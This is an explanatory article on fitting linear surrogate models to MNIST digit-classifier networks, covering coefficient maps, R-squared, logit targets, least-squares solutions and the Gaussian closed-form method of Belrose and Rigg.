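# Linear surrogate models of digit-recognition networks: what the pixel coefficients show and how far R-squared can be trusted

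## A digit network, its ten outputs and a linear model of one of them

A linear surrogate is a linear model that predicts the output of a more complicated model. For a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, the surrogate takes the brightness of every pixel in an image and predicts the score that the network gives to one digit, say 3. It has one coefficient per pixel, so an analyst can arrange the coefficients in the image's grid and draw them as a picture, called a coefficient map. Researchers use these maps to see which parts of an image raise or lower the score, and they use R-squared to judge how closely the surrogate's predictions match the network's scores.

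The usual test bed is MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers took digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students, scaled each one to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and placed its centre of mass at the centre of a 28 by 28 image. Most of the ink therefore lies in the middle, and some pixels near the border are blank in almost every image. A network receives each image as a list of 784 numbers. The files store each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 (empty background) to 255 (full stroke), which researchers commonly divide by 255 to give a value between 0 and 1.

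### From pixels to a digit

The simplest network that classifies digits well has a single hidden layer of units between the pixels and the outputs. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values, using its own weights, and adds a constant. It then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ten output units, one per digit, each compute a weighted sum of the hidden values and add a constant. These ten raw scores are the logits. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a tutorial from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, builds a network of this kind with 40 hidden units and 31,810 adjustable numbers. After deliberately short training, it classifies 95.3% of its held-out images correctly.

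ReLU is the only nonlinear part of this network. Without it, each logit would be a weighted sum of the pixels, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, and a linear surrogate could reproduce it exactly. With ReLU, a hidden unit contributes to the logit for some images and outputs zero for others. The effect of one pixel therefore depends on the rest of the image, and there may be no single set of 784 coefficients that is right for all images.

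The softmax function turns the ten logits into ten probabilities that sum to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If an image gets a logit of 4 for the digit 3, a logit of 2 for the digit 8, and 0 for the other eight digits, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and eight ones, which add up to 70. The probability of a 3 is then 0.78, that of an 8 is about 0.11, and each remaining digit gets a little over 0.01. The network's answer is the digit with the highest probability, which is always the digit with the highest logit. Adding 5 to all ten logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of 4 means little without the other nine logits.

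The network's last step is softmax, so a surrogate can approximate either the scores that go into it, called logits, or the probabilities that come out. *nn2poly* (2024), which presents a software package for rewriting networks as polynomials, gives an example with a network that classifies penguins into three species. The example first compares the polynomials with the network's raw linear outputs, then compares the two again, as a separate check, after applying softmax and choosing the most likely species. The surrogates below also approximate a logit unless stated otherwise.

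### Fitting a line to the network

To build the surrogate, the analyst feeds many images to the trained network without changing it and records the logit for the same digit each time. Each image becomes one row of a table, containing its 784 pixel values and the recorded logit. Linear regression then finds the 784 coefficients and one constant that predict the logit from the pixel values with the smallest average squared error.

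Each coefficient is the amount by which the surrogate's prediction changes when that pixel goes from 0 to 1 and all the others stay put. The constant, or intercept, is the prediction for an image with every pixel at 0. For any given image, the residual is the network's output minus the surrogate's prediction. R-squared condenses the residuals into one figure:

R-squared = 1 − (mean squared residual) / (variance of the network's output)

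The variance is the average squared distance of the network's output from its mean. It is also the mean squared error of a surrogate that predicts this mean for every image. An R-squared of 1 therefore means that the surrogate matches the network on every image, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the mean.

A full surrogate is too large to work out by hand, and with three images its 785 free numbers could fit any scores. This example therefore uses a one-pixel image and a network with one hidden unit. The hidden unit computes max(0, brightness − 0.5), and the logit is 2 plus 12 times the result. For three images with brightness 0, 0.5 and 1, the least-squares line for the logit is 1 + 6 × brightness.

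| Brightness | Network's logit | Surrogate's prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The squared residuals are 1, 4 and 1, with a mean of 2. The logits average 4 and lie 2, 2 and 4 away from that average, so their variance is (4 + 4 + 16) / 3 = 8. R-squared is therefore 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. The coefficient of 6 is the slope that fits these three images with the least squared error. It doesn't match the network's own slope at any brightness, because the logit is flat below a brightness of 0.5 and climbs at a rate of 12 above it.

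Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, calls the same ratio the "linearity score" and uses it to measure fidelity, meaning how closely a surrogate reproduces the network's output. A network can learn its task well and still have a low R-squared. In one test case, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network learned the curve almost perfectly, but its linear surrogate scored −0.01. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best-fitting line is flat. The score can fall below zero when the surrogate is tested on data it was not fitted to.

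### Two pictures that resemble a coefficient map

One can also train a linear classifier directly on the true labels, without the network. It also has a coefficient for every pixel and digit, and it does reasonably well. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) reports 92.46% test accuracy on MNIST for a logistic regression, the standard model of this type, trained for comparison. But the classifier's coefficients describe how pixels relate to digits in the data, while a surrogate's describe how pixels relate to the scores of one particular network, including its mistakes. If the third image in the table above turned out to be mislabeled, correcting the label would change a classifier trained on the labels but not the surrogate, because the surrogate is fitted without labels.

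The two linear models can differ a good deal. Eshbaugh fitted both on a dataset of medical insurance costs. The model trained on the true costs accounted for 78% of their variance. The surrogate accounted for 67%, even though the network it was trained to copy predicted the costs better than either linear model.

Plots of first-layer weights, which are common in tutorials, are also closely related to plots of the linear model's coefficients. Each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights, which also fit into a 28 by 28 grid, and the scikit-learn page plots sixteen of its 40 units this way. Each plot describes a single hidden unit rather than a digit. The logit for 3 depends on all 40 units, some with positive and some with negative output weights. Multiplying the two layers of weights together gives one picture per digit, but that picture shows the true effect of a pixel only where every hidden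 unit is above zero. In the one-pixel network the product is 12, which is right for bright images and wrong for dark ones.

### One fit for the dataset, or one for each image

The surrogate described so far is global, meaning that it uses a single set of coefficients for a whole dataset. According to the textbook chapter *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, global methods describe a model's average behaviour, often as expected values over the data distribution. A local surrogate approximates the network only for inputs close to one image.

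The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to explain single predictions of any classifier. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the standard version handles an image. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and makes about a thousand altered copies, switching each patch on or off with equal probability. It fills each switched-off patch with that patch's average colour or a fixed colour such as black. It then runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that keep more of the original. The linear model's inputs are the on-off switches, so it has one coefficient per patch rather than one per pixel.

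Garreau and Mardaoui also applied LIME to an MNIST digit, replacing the network with a simple rule that outputs 1 if every pixel in a marked shape is brighter than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the shape falls inside one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of about 1. If it spans two patches, each gets about a half, and if it spans three, each gets about a quarter. Because the size of a LIME coefficient depends on how the image is divided into patches, even when the rule stays the same, it can't be compared with the size of a pixel coefficient in a global surrogate.

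Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a surrogate can be faithful near one image and wrong elsewhere. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the surrogate matches the network everywhere. But R-squared measures fit on average, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good fit near any particular image. In the one-pixel example, local fits have a slope of 0 around a brightness of 0.2 and a slope of 12 around 0.9. The global line has an R-squared of 0.75 but the wrong slope at both brightnesses.

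### Where the method comes from

Training a simple model on a network's outputs goes back at least to the 1990s. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, an algorithm that produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the inputs, to give a readable account of what a network has learned. TREPAN used the network as an oracle, which means it could generate new cases wherever it needed them and label them with the network's output. The paper reports both accuracy, the share of test cases that the tree classified correctly, and fidelity, the share on which it agreed with the network. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree had 94.1% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy, compared with 84.5% accuracy for the network and 71.0% for a conventional tree trained on the data alone. The tree trained using the network was more accurate than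 the conventional tree, the reverse of what happened with the insurance costs, so neither result is a general rule.

Drawing the fitted numbers as an image has a separate origin, in the study of the senses. In reverse correlation, an experimenter adds random noise to a sound or picture, notes the response on each trial, and averages the noise separately for each response. The difference between the averages shows where the noise affected the decision. According to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, the method arose from a question about hearing posed by Ahumada and Lovell, but researchers have since used it mostly on vision. Physiologists do much the same with single neurons when they average the stimuli that precede a spike. Borji and Lin, who applied these techniques to digit networks, note that the average needs a correction when neighbouring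 parts of the stimulus vary together, as the pixels of a handwritten digit do. The corrected version is equivalent to least-squares linear regression, the fit that produces a coefficient map.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer on MNIST, derived its best linear approximation at successive stages of training, and drew the coefficients for the digit 3 as a picture. The picture is noise early in training, and a recognisable 3 appears later. They propose using such pictures to interpret networks when the R-squared is high. Whether that is sound depends on what a 3 in the coefficients shows about how the network scores an image, and on how much a high R-squared, which measures average error on one set of images, establishes about the network itself.

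## How the surrogate is fitted

To fit a surrogate for one digit, an analyst needs a trained network, a set of images and a least-squares solver. For the digit 3 the steps are:

1. Choose the images, scale their pixels to run from 0 to 1, and set some images aside for testing.
2. Run the network on every image and record its score for 3.
3. Subtract from each pixel its mean over the fitting images, and subtract from the scores their own mean.
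4. Solve the least-squares equations for the 784 coefficients, and work out the intercept from the means.
5. Predict the scores of the test images and compute R-squared on them.
6. Arrange the coefficients in a 28 by 28 grid and colour them on a scale centred at zero.

The arithmetic is routine, but the score chosen in step 2 and the coefficient units used in step 6 can each change the picture a great deal.

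### Choosing the images

Least squares fits the surrogate to one particular set of images, so the surrogate describes how the network scores images of that kind. With MNIST, the obvious plan is to fit on the 60,000 training images and test on the other 10,000. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*, split the data this way for a linear classifier that separates zeros from the other digits. They fit it to the true labels, but the procedure is the same for a network's scores. The split also tests the surrogate on unfamiliar handwriting because, according to Hugging Face's MNIST page, different people wrote the training and test images.

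One drawback is that the network has usually learned from those same 60,000 images and may have memorised some of their quirks. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained small networks to mimic the scores of larger ones. They report that this works best when the unlabelled examples far outnumber the training set and don't coincide with it, since the large network is more likely to have overfitted on the training set. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they added a million outside images to the 50,000 training images. Their goal was an accurate mimic, but an analyst who wants to know how a network scores its own training images should fit the surrogate on those images.

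The surrogate can also be fitted without individual images. Belrose and Rigg assumed that each digit's images follow a Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances as the real images, which let them calculate the surrogate directly from the network's weights.

### Logit or probability

The probability of a 3 must stay between 0 and 1, but a straight line has no such limits. Near 0 or 1, even a large change in the logit can barely move the probability. Suppose a network distinguishes only 3s from 8s, its logit for 8 is always 0, and brightening one pixel in equal steps takes the logit for 3 from −4 to 0, then 4, then 8. The probability of a 3 goes from 0.018 to 0.5, then 0.982, then 0.9997. A line fits the four logits exactly, but the best line through the four probabilities has an R-squared of 0.90 and predicts a probability of 1.14 for the last one.

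The same effect makes a coefficient for the probability hard to interpret, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal values between two runs of a network, makes this point and recommends measures that are roughly linear in the logits.

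Ba and Caruana found that their mimics learned better from logits than from probabilities, whether they measured the error in the probabilities by its square or by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. In their example, a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A mimic trained on these probabilities can treat the first two as zero with almost no increase in error, although their logits are 10 apart. The mimics had hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether linear surrogates also learn better from logits, but the argument about small probabilities applies to them too.

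Fitting the surrogate to logits has its own drawback, because a large difference in a logit can correspond to a tiny difference in probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama 2, calculates that a logit has to rise by 9.22, with the others fixed, to move a probability from 99% to 99.9999%. Least squares will adjust the surrogate's coefficients to fit this difference, even though the network is almost certain in both cases. A good fit to the logits may therefore come mostly from images the network classifies with near certainty, which is a problem if the question is about borderline images.

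### The part of the logits that never affects the answer

Adding the same amount to all ten logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, point out that this amount can be any function of the image. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a numerical check of this with ten classes and 1,000 random inputs. Adding a shift that varied with the input but was the same for every class changed no probability by more than about 3 parts in 100 trillion, which is rounding error.

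A raw logit can therefore contain a part that depends on the pixels but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows this with invented logits for a network that recognizes only three digits.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for 3, 8 and 5 | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 1, −3 |
| Probability of a 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Raw logit for 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Logit for 3 minus the mean of all three | 1 | 1 | 2 |
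| Logit for 3 minus logit for 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose images A and B differ only in one corner pixel, which is 0 in A and 1 in B, and that this pixel always adds 3 times its brightness to every logit. A surrogate fitted to the raw logit for any digit will then add 3 to the corner pixel's coefficient. The map for the digit 3 would suggest that ink in the corner makes that digit more likely, although it has no effect on any probability. In image C, the logit for the digit 5 has dropped, which makes the digit 3 more likely, but a surrogate of the raw logit for 3 misses this because that logit hasn't changed.

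Subtracting the mean of the logits solves both problems. It removes anything common to all the digits, leaving a score for how far the logit for 3 is above the average logit. But the score counts every other digit equally, including those whose probability is close to zero. In a ten-digit network, if the logit for 1 falls from −10 to −20 on an image that is clearly a 3, the mean-subtracted score for 3 rises by 1 but its probability hardly changes.

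The difference between two logits also removes the shared part, and it suits a narrower question, such as what makes the network classify an image as 3 rather than 8. It does not measure the logits of the other eight digits, as image C shows. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more than other measures but warn that a difference can grow because the correct answer's logit rises or because the wrong one's falls, so they advise checking the two separately.

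The maps for score differences and mean-subtracted scores don't require new fits. When a score is the sum of two parts, its least-squares coefficients are the sum of the coefficients for the parts. The map for "3 minus 8" is therefore the raw map for 3 minus the raw map for 8, and the mean-subtracted map for 3 is its raw map minus the average of all ten. R-squared values can't be subtracted this way, so the analyst has to compute R-squared separately for each target.

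The size of the shared part in an ordinary digit network has to be measured, but Lerma and Lucas show how large it could be. They modified VGG19, an image classifier trained on photographs, by adding to every logit ten times the total activity at the top-left position of a late layer. The classifier's probabilities didn't change, and neither did heatmaps computed from them. Heatmaps computed from the logits, which had previously highlighted a football or a dog, now highlighted the top-left corner whatever the picture showed.

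That was deliberate tampering, but training wouldn't correct a shared part that arose by accident. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that softmax cancels these shifts, so training doesn't push them to follow the image's content in any systematic way. The usual training signal for each logit is its digit's probability, minus 1 if that digit is correct. For image A, if it really is a 3, the signals are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the output weights across digits, and the shared part remains a more or less random mixture of the hidden units' outputs.

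Some researchers think the part shared by all the logits is informative. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, call individual logits "meaningless on their own", then ask why maps derived from them so often look sensible. They suggest that a logit partly reflects how typical an image is of its class, and they found that training a network to strengthen this link made its maps more structured and informative. Ba and Caruana compare logits of 10, 20 and 30 with logits of −10, 0 and 10. Both sets give the same probabilities, but they think the network's internal state is very different in the two cases and want the mimic to learn the difference. That is reasonable when the goal is to copy the network's internals, but the shared part is a distraction when explaining why the network answered 3, so the mean-subtracted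 logit is the safer default.

Networks that apply a further nonlinear function to the logits before softmax, such as a smooth cap on their size, are an exception. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) shows that adding the same constant to every logit before the cap no longer shifts them all equally after it, and so can change the predictions. For such a network, the analyst should record the scores after the cap. The simple digit networks described above have no such step.

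### Solving for the coefficients

Centring the data in step 3 subtracts each column's average over all the images, whereas the mean-subtracted logit subtracts the average over the ten digits within a single image. Centring doesn't change the coefficients. It only removes the intercept from the equations, and the analyst can restore it at the end.

Write X for the table of centred pixel values, with one row per image and one column per pixel, y for the list of centred scores and b for the list of coefficients. The coefficients with the smallest total squared error satisfy the normal equations:

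XᵀX b = Xᵀy

intercept = mean score − (sum over pixels of coefficient × mean brightness)

The entry of XᵀX for two pixels is the product of their centred values, summed over the images, so it is large when the two tend to be bright together. Each entry of Xᵀy is the same sum for one pixel and the score. Setting the derivative of the squared error with respect to each coefficient to zero gives the normal equations. At the solution, the residuals have no linear relation to any pixel.

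Here is a case with two pixels, P and Q, and four images.

| Image | P | Q | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Both pixels average 0.5 and the scores average 3. After centring, the normal equations are

0.5 × b(P) + 0.5 × b(Q) = 3

0.5 × b(P) + 1 × b(Q) = 4

Subtracting the first from the second gives b(Q) = 2, and then b(P) = 4. The intercept is 3 − (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 0. MNIST gives 784 such equations, which a laptop can solve in well under a second. The left-hand side depends only on the images, so the slowest part of the calculation has to be done only once for all ten digits, as Boyd and Vandenberghe note for their digit classifiers.

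### Pixels that are never lit

Suppose a third pixel, R, is 0 in all four images. Its normal equation is 0 × b(P) + 0 × b(Q) + 0 × b(R) = 0, which is true for any value of b(R). Setting b(R) to 0 or to a million therefore gives the same predictions for these images and the same R-squared.

MNIST has dozens of pixels that, like R, are zero in every image. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) counts 65 across all 70,000 images. The figure usually given for the 60,000 training images is 67, and a smaller sample will have more. Plain least squares therefore has no unique solution on MNIST, and a program that tries to invert XᵀX directly will fail or return meaningless coefficients.

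Pixels that do light up can also have coefficients that are not unique. If two border pixels always have equal brightness in the chosen images, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. If that sum is 2, then 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, gives the general rule that when some columns of the table are combinations of others, the coefficients are not unique but the fitted values are.

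A standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. For the matched pair, this is 1 and 1, whose squares sum to 2, rather than 2 and 0, whose squares sum to 4. A pixel that is never lit gets a coefficient of exactly 0, since any other value would increase the sum without improving the fit. Most numerical libraries have a least-squares routine that returns this solution.

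Ridge regression is the other common choice. It minimises

(mean squared residual) + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

where λ is a positive number that the analyst sets. With n images, this adds nλ to each diagonal entry of XᵀX. The equation for R becomes nλ × b(R) = 0, so ridge also assigns exactly 0 to a pixel that is never lit. Christensen shows that the ridge solution is always unique and approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ shrinks towards zero. Unlike the minimum-norm solution, ridge also changes the coefficients that the data do determine. With λ = 0.125 in the four-image example, b(P) drops from 4 to 2 and b(Q) stays at 2. Analysts often accept this because the penalty also steadies coefficients that would otherwise be noisy.

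A third method, gradient descent, starts from initial coefficients and improves them step by step, but it never changes the coefficient of a pixel that is always zero. According to Christensen, if the coefficients start at zero and the procedure converges, it reaches the minimum-norm solution. If they start at random values, as they do by default in most neural-network software, the always-zero pixels keep their random coefficients, and the map has a border of speckle that has nothing to do with the network.

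A corner pixel's coefficient of exactly 0 is a convention of the fitting method. The network might well respond to ink in that corner if there were any.

### Brightness units or standard deviations

The coefficients so far are per unit of brightness. Many analysts standardise the pixels before fitting, dividing each centred pixel by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between images. Each coefficient then gives the change in the prediction when that pixel increases by one standard deviation, and it equals the original coefficient times the standard deviation.

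In an invented example, two pixels vary independently. The central pixel is fully lit in half the images and dark in the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The border pixel is fully lit in one image in a hundred and dark in the rest, so its standard deviation is about 0.1. Plain least squares gives the central pixel a coefficient of 2 and the border pixel a coefficient of 5.

| | Central pixel | Border pixel |
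|---|---|---|
| Least squares, per unit of brightness | 2 | 5 |
| Least squares, per standard deviation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ridge on raw pixels, per unit of brightness | 1.92 | 2.5 |
| Ridge on standardised pixels, per unit of brightness | 1.98 | 4.95 |

The border pixel's coefficient is two and a half times as large as the central pixel's in the first row, but half as large in the second. Both rows describe the same surrogate and give the same prediction for every image. The coefficients in the first row show how much the score would change if a pixel were lit, and they are the ones to multiply by an image's pixel values to get its score. Those in the second row show which pixels account for more of the variation in the score across the dataset, at least when pixels vary independently, as these do.

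With ridge, standardising changes the surrogate itself. The last two rows use a λ of 0.01. For independent pixels, ridge multiplies each coefficient by variance / (variance + λ), where the variance is the standard deviation squared. On raw pixels the central coefficient keeps 96% of its size and the border coefficient only half. Standardising gives every pixel a variance of 1, so both keep 99%. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes standardising first as the usual convention for ridge, and Christensen says the penalty makes little sense unless the inputs share a common scale. Pixels already share one, since they all run from black to white. For a coefficient map there is a good case for not standardising, because it removes most of the shrinkage from the coefficients that the data determine least precisely. Standardising also fails for never-lit pixels, whose standard deviation is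 zero, unless the analyst drops them first.

### Drawing the map

The colour scale should extend equally far in both directions from a neutral colour at zero. Plotting software often stretches it from the lowest value to the highest instead. If the coefficients run from −1 to 5, the neutral colour then falls at 2, and a pixel with a coefficient of 1 appears in the colour meant for evidence against the digit. Maps for different digits should also have the same limits so that readers can compare them.

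A few extreme coefficients can stretch the colour scale so far that the rest of the map looks blank. For their map of the digit 0, in the chapter *Least squares classification*, Boyd and Vandenberghe cut the scale off at −0.1 and 0.1, so every coefficient beyond those limits gets the end colour. They had also removed all pixels that were non-zero in fewer than 600 of the 60,000 training images, which left 493 of the 784. The invented border pixel above, lit in one image in a hundred, would only just have met this threshold. Dropped pixels, and never-lit pixels whose coefficients the solver sets to 0, should have a separate colour such as grey. In the neutral colour they look the same as pixels with plenty of data and a fitted coefficient near 0.

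## What a coefficient measures

Dividing both sides of the normal equations by the number of images turns their sums into covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Write C for the table of covariances between every pair of pixels, with each pixel's variance on the diagonal, and c for the list of covariances between each pixel and the network's output. The equations become C b = c, and their solution is

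b = C⁻¹ c

intercept = mean output − (sum over pixels of coefficient × mean brightness)

The formula also defines the coefficients for the population, the distribution of images from which the dataset was sampled, and a fit to the dataset estimates them. C has an inverse only if the analyst first drops the always-blank pixels and any pixel that is a linear combination of the others.

With a single pixel, the formula reduces to the pixel's covariance with the score divided by the pixel's variance. With several, the inverse corrects for pixels that vary together. In the four-image example above, P has a variance of 0.125, Q has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.125. Their covariances with the score are 0.75 for P and 1 for Q. A surrogate with only P has a coefficient of 0.75 / 0.125 = 6, and one with only Q has a coefficient of 1 / 0.25 = 4. Fitting both pixels together gives 4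 for P and 2 for Q. The single-pixel coefficients are larger because P and Q tend to be bright together, so each includes part of the other pixel's effect.

### Holding the other pixels fixed

A coefficient gives the exact change in the surrogate's prediction when one pixel goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. It is at best an average of the corresponding changes in the network's output. In the first two of the four images, Q is 0, and the network's score stays at 1 as P goes from 0 to 0.5, a slope of 0. In the other two, Q is 1, and the score rises from 3 to 7 as P goes from 0.5 to 1, a slope of 8. P's coefficient of 4 is the average of these two slopes.

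Almost no two images of real handwriting differ in only one pixel, so least squares adjusts for the other pixels instead. This is equivalent to predicting a pixel's brightness from all the other pixels with a linear fit, then regressing the output on the part of the brightness that the fit misses. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assumption Lean Regression* that the "all else equal" reading holds strictly only when the true response is linear. They offer a reading that always holds, in which the coefficient is an average ratio of differences in the output to differences in the input, linearly adjusted for the other inputs. The average runs over all pairs of data points, with weights proportional to the squared distance between the points in each pair.

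We can check this with the one-pixel network from the start, whose logits at brightness 0, 0.5 and 1 were 2, 2 and 8. The three pairs of images have slopes of 0, 12 and 6, and squared distances of 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so the pair furthest apart counts four times as much as either of the others. The weighted average is (0 × 0.25 + 12 × 0.25 + 6 × 1) / 1.5 = 6, which matches the coefficient found earlier.

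Which pairs exist, how far apart they are and what the linear adjustment is all depend on the images, so a coefficient describes the dataset as well as the network. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for a fixed response function, the population coefficients depend on the input distribution if and only if the function is nonlinear. A strictly linear network would therefore have the same coefficient map on any dataset that determines its coefficients.

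Comparing coefficient maps can mislead an analyst because the coefficients depend on the inputs used in the fit. Berk and colleagues imagine a study of income and education in which men and women share one curved relationship but have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted to each group have different slopes, and the analyst wrongly concludes that education affects income differently for men and women. In the same way, surrogates fitted separately to thin and bold handwriting could produce different maps of the same network. Removing a pixel from the fit also changes the coefficients of the pixels that vary with it, and Berk and colleagues note that a coefficient can even change sign.

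A surrogate's coefficients vary with the sample of images used to fit it, even though the network is deterministic and always gives the same image the same score. Buja and colleagues illustrate this by drawing two small samples of points from one noise-free curve and fitting a line to each. The two lines differ because of the curvature, since samples from a noise-free straight line would give identical fits.

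### The average gradient and Stein's lemma

The gradient of a logit at one image is a list of 784 slopes, one per pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel brightens very slightly while the others actually stay fixed. Software for training networks routinely computes the gradient without a regression. Averaging the gradient over many images gives another 28 by 28 picture, which matches the coefficient map for one kind of input.

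That input is Gaussian, and the result that links the two pictures is Stein's lemma. For a single Gaussian input x with mean μ and variance σ², and a function f with slope f′, the lemma is

covariance of x and f(x) = σ² × average of f′(x)

The proof uses the fact that the slope of the Gaussian density at every point equals the density times −(x − μ)/σ². The covariance is the integral of (x − μ) × f(x) × density, so it also equals −σ² times the integral of f(x) × (slope of the density). Integration by parts moves the slope from the density to f and removes the minus sign. The boundary terms vanish because the density falls towards zero quickly. A ReLU has no slope at its kink, but a Gaussian input lands exactly there with probability zero, so the kink doesn't affect the result.

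With many Gaussian inputs, which may vary together, the lemma becomes c = C × (average gradient). Putting this into the formula for the coefficients gives

b = C⁻¹ c = C⁻¹ C × (average gradient) = average gradient

For Gaussian inputs, the coefficient map is therefore the average gradient. If the brightness in the one-pixel network followed a Gaussian distribution centred at 0.5, half the inputs would lie on the flat part and half on the part with slope 12, so the coefficient would be 6 whatever the spread. Moving the centre up by one standard deviation would put 84% of inputs on the slope and raise the coefficient to about 10.1, even though the network had not changed.

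*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this equality for explanations of a single image. Both methods it compares use many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at these copies, while a simplified LIME fits an unweighted linear model to the outputs at the same copies, with one coefficient per input. With enough copies, both give C⁻¹ c, where C is now the covariance of the noise. The theorem allows any invertible covariance, so centring the noise on the average digit and giving it the covariance of the pixels yields the global result above.

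In the guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of copies needed to average gradients (SmoothGrad) grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number needed for the linear fit grows slightly faster than the number of inputs. Both methods needed far fewer copies in their experiments than the theory requires, but SmoothGrad still stabilized with fewer copies than the linear fit.

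### Computing the surrogate from the weights

Stein's lemma is what lets Belrose and Rigg calculate the surrogate of a one-hidden-layer network from its weights. Call the number that a hidden unit passes to its ReLU the unit's total. If the pixels are jointly Gaussian, so is the total. Its mean m comes from the unit's weights and the mean image, and its standard deviation s from the weights and C. The ReLU has slope 1 when the total is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average slope is the probability that the total is positive. For a Gaussian, that is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Stein's lemma then gives

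covariance of a pixel and the unit's output = (covariance of the pixel and the total) × Φ(m/s)

Adding up the hidden units with their output weights gives c, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the coefficients. For ReLU units the result simplifies to

coefficient of a pixel = sum over hidden units of (output weight × weight from the pixel × Φ(m/s))

Multiplying the two layers of weights together treats every hidden unit as always on. The formula corrects this by counting each unit in proportion to how often it is on, which can reverse the sign of a coefficient. In the invented network below, the two pixels are independent Gaussians with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, so s equals 1 for both units.

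| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from pixels 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 4 and −3 |
| Constant | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean total, m | 0 | 1 |
| Share of inputs with the unit on | 0.5 | 0.841 |
| Output weight | 2 | −1 |

For pixel 1, the product of the weights is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, but the surrogate's coefficient is 2 × 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 4 × 0.841 = −0.37. For pixel 2, the product is 11 and the coefficient is 6.52.

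Computing the intercept also requires the network's mean output. Belrose and Rigg show that a ReLU unit's mean output is m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s), where φ is the standard normal density. This mean is 0.40 for unit A and 1.08 for unit B.

A single Gaussian is a poor description of ten different digits, so Belrose and Rigg extend the method to a mixture with one Gaussian component per digit. The law of total covariance splits each covariance into a part within digits and a part between them:

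C = (average of the digits' own pixel covariances) + (covariance of the digits' mean images)

c = (average of the digits' own pixel-output covariances) + (covariance of the digits' mean images with their mean outputs)

The averages weight each digit by its share of the images. Applying Stein's lemma to each digit separately gives the within-digit part of c, and the formula for a unit's mean output gives the between-digit part. The coefficients are again C⁻¹ c.

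For a mixture, however, the coefficients generally do not equal the average gradient. Suppose a single pixel has a mean brightness of 0.2 in one digit and 0.8 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each, and the two digits are equally common. The logit is 0 below a brightness of 0.4, rises steadily to 6 at 0.6 and stays there. Nearly every image lies on a flat stretch, so the average gradient is almost zero. But the digits' mean logits differ by 6, which gives a between-digit covariance of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The pixel's total variance is 0.05² + 0.3² = 0.0925, so the coefficient is about 9.7. It reflects the difference between the two groups of images, which the gradients at those images do not capture.

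### Pixels that are exactly zero

According to Belrose and Rigg, people find it hard to tell samples of such a mixture from real MNIST digits. They also defend the Gaussian assumption because it stops the surrogate from fitting the peculiarities of one training set. Where the assumption is too restrictive, they advise starting from the closed-form solution and refining it by gradient descent on samples of the desired kind.

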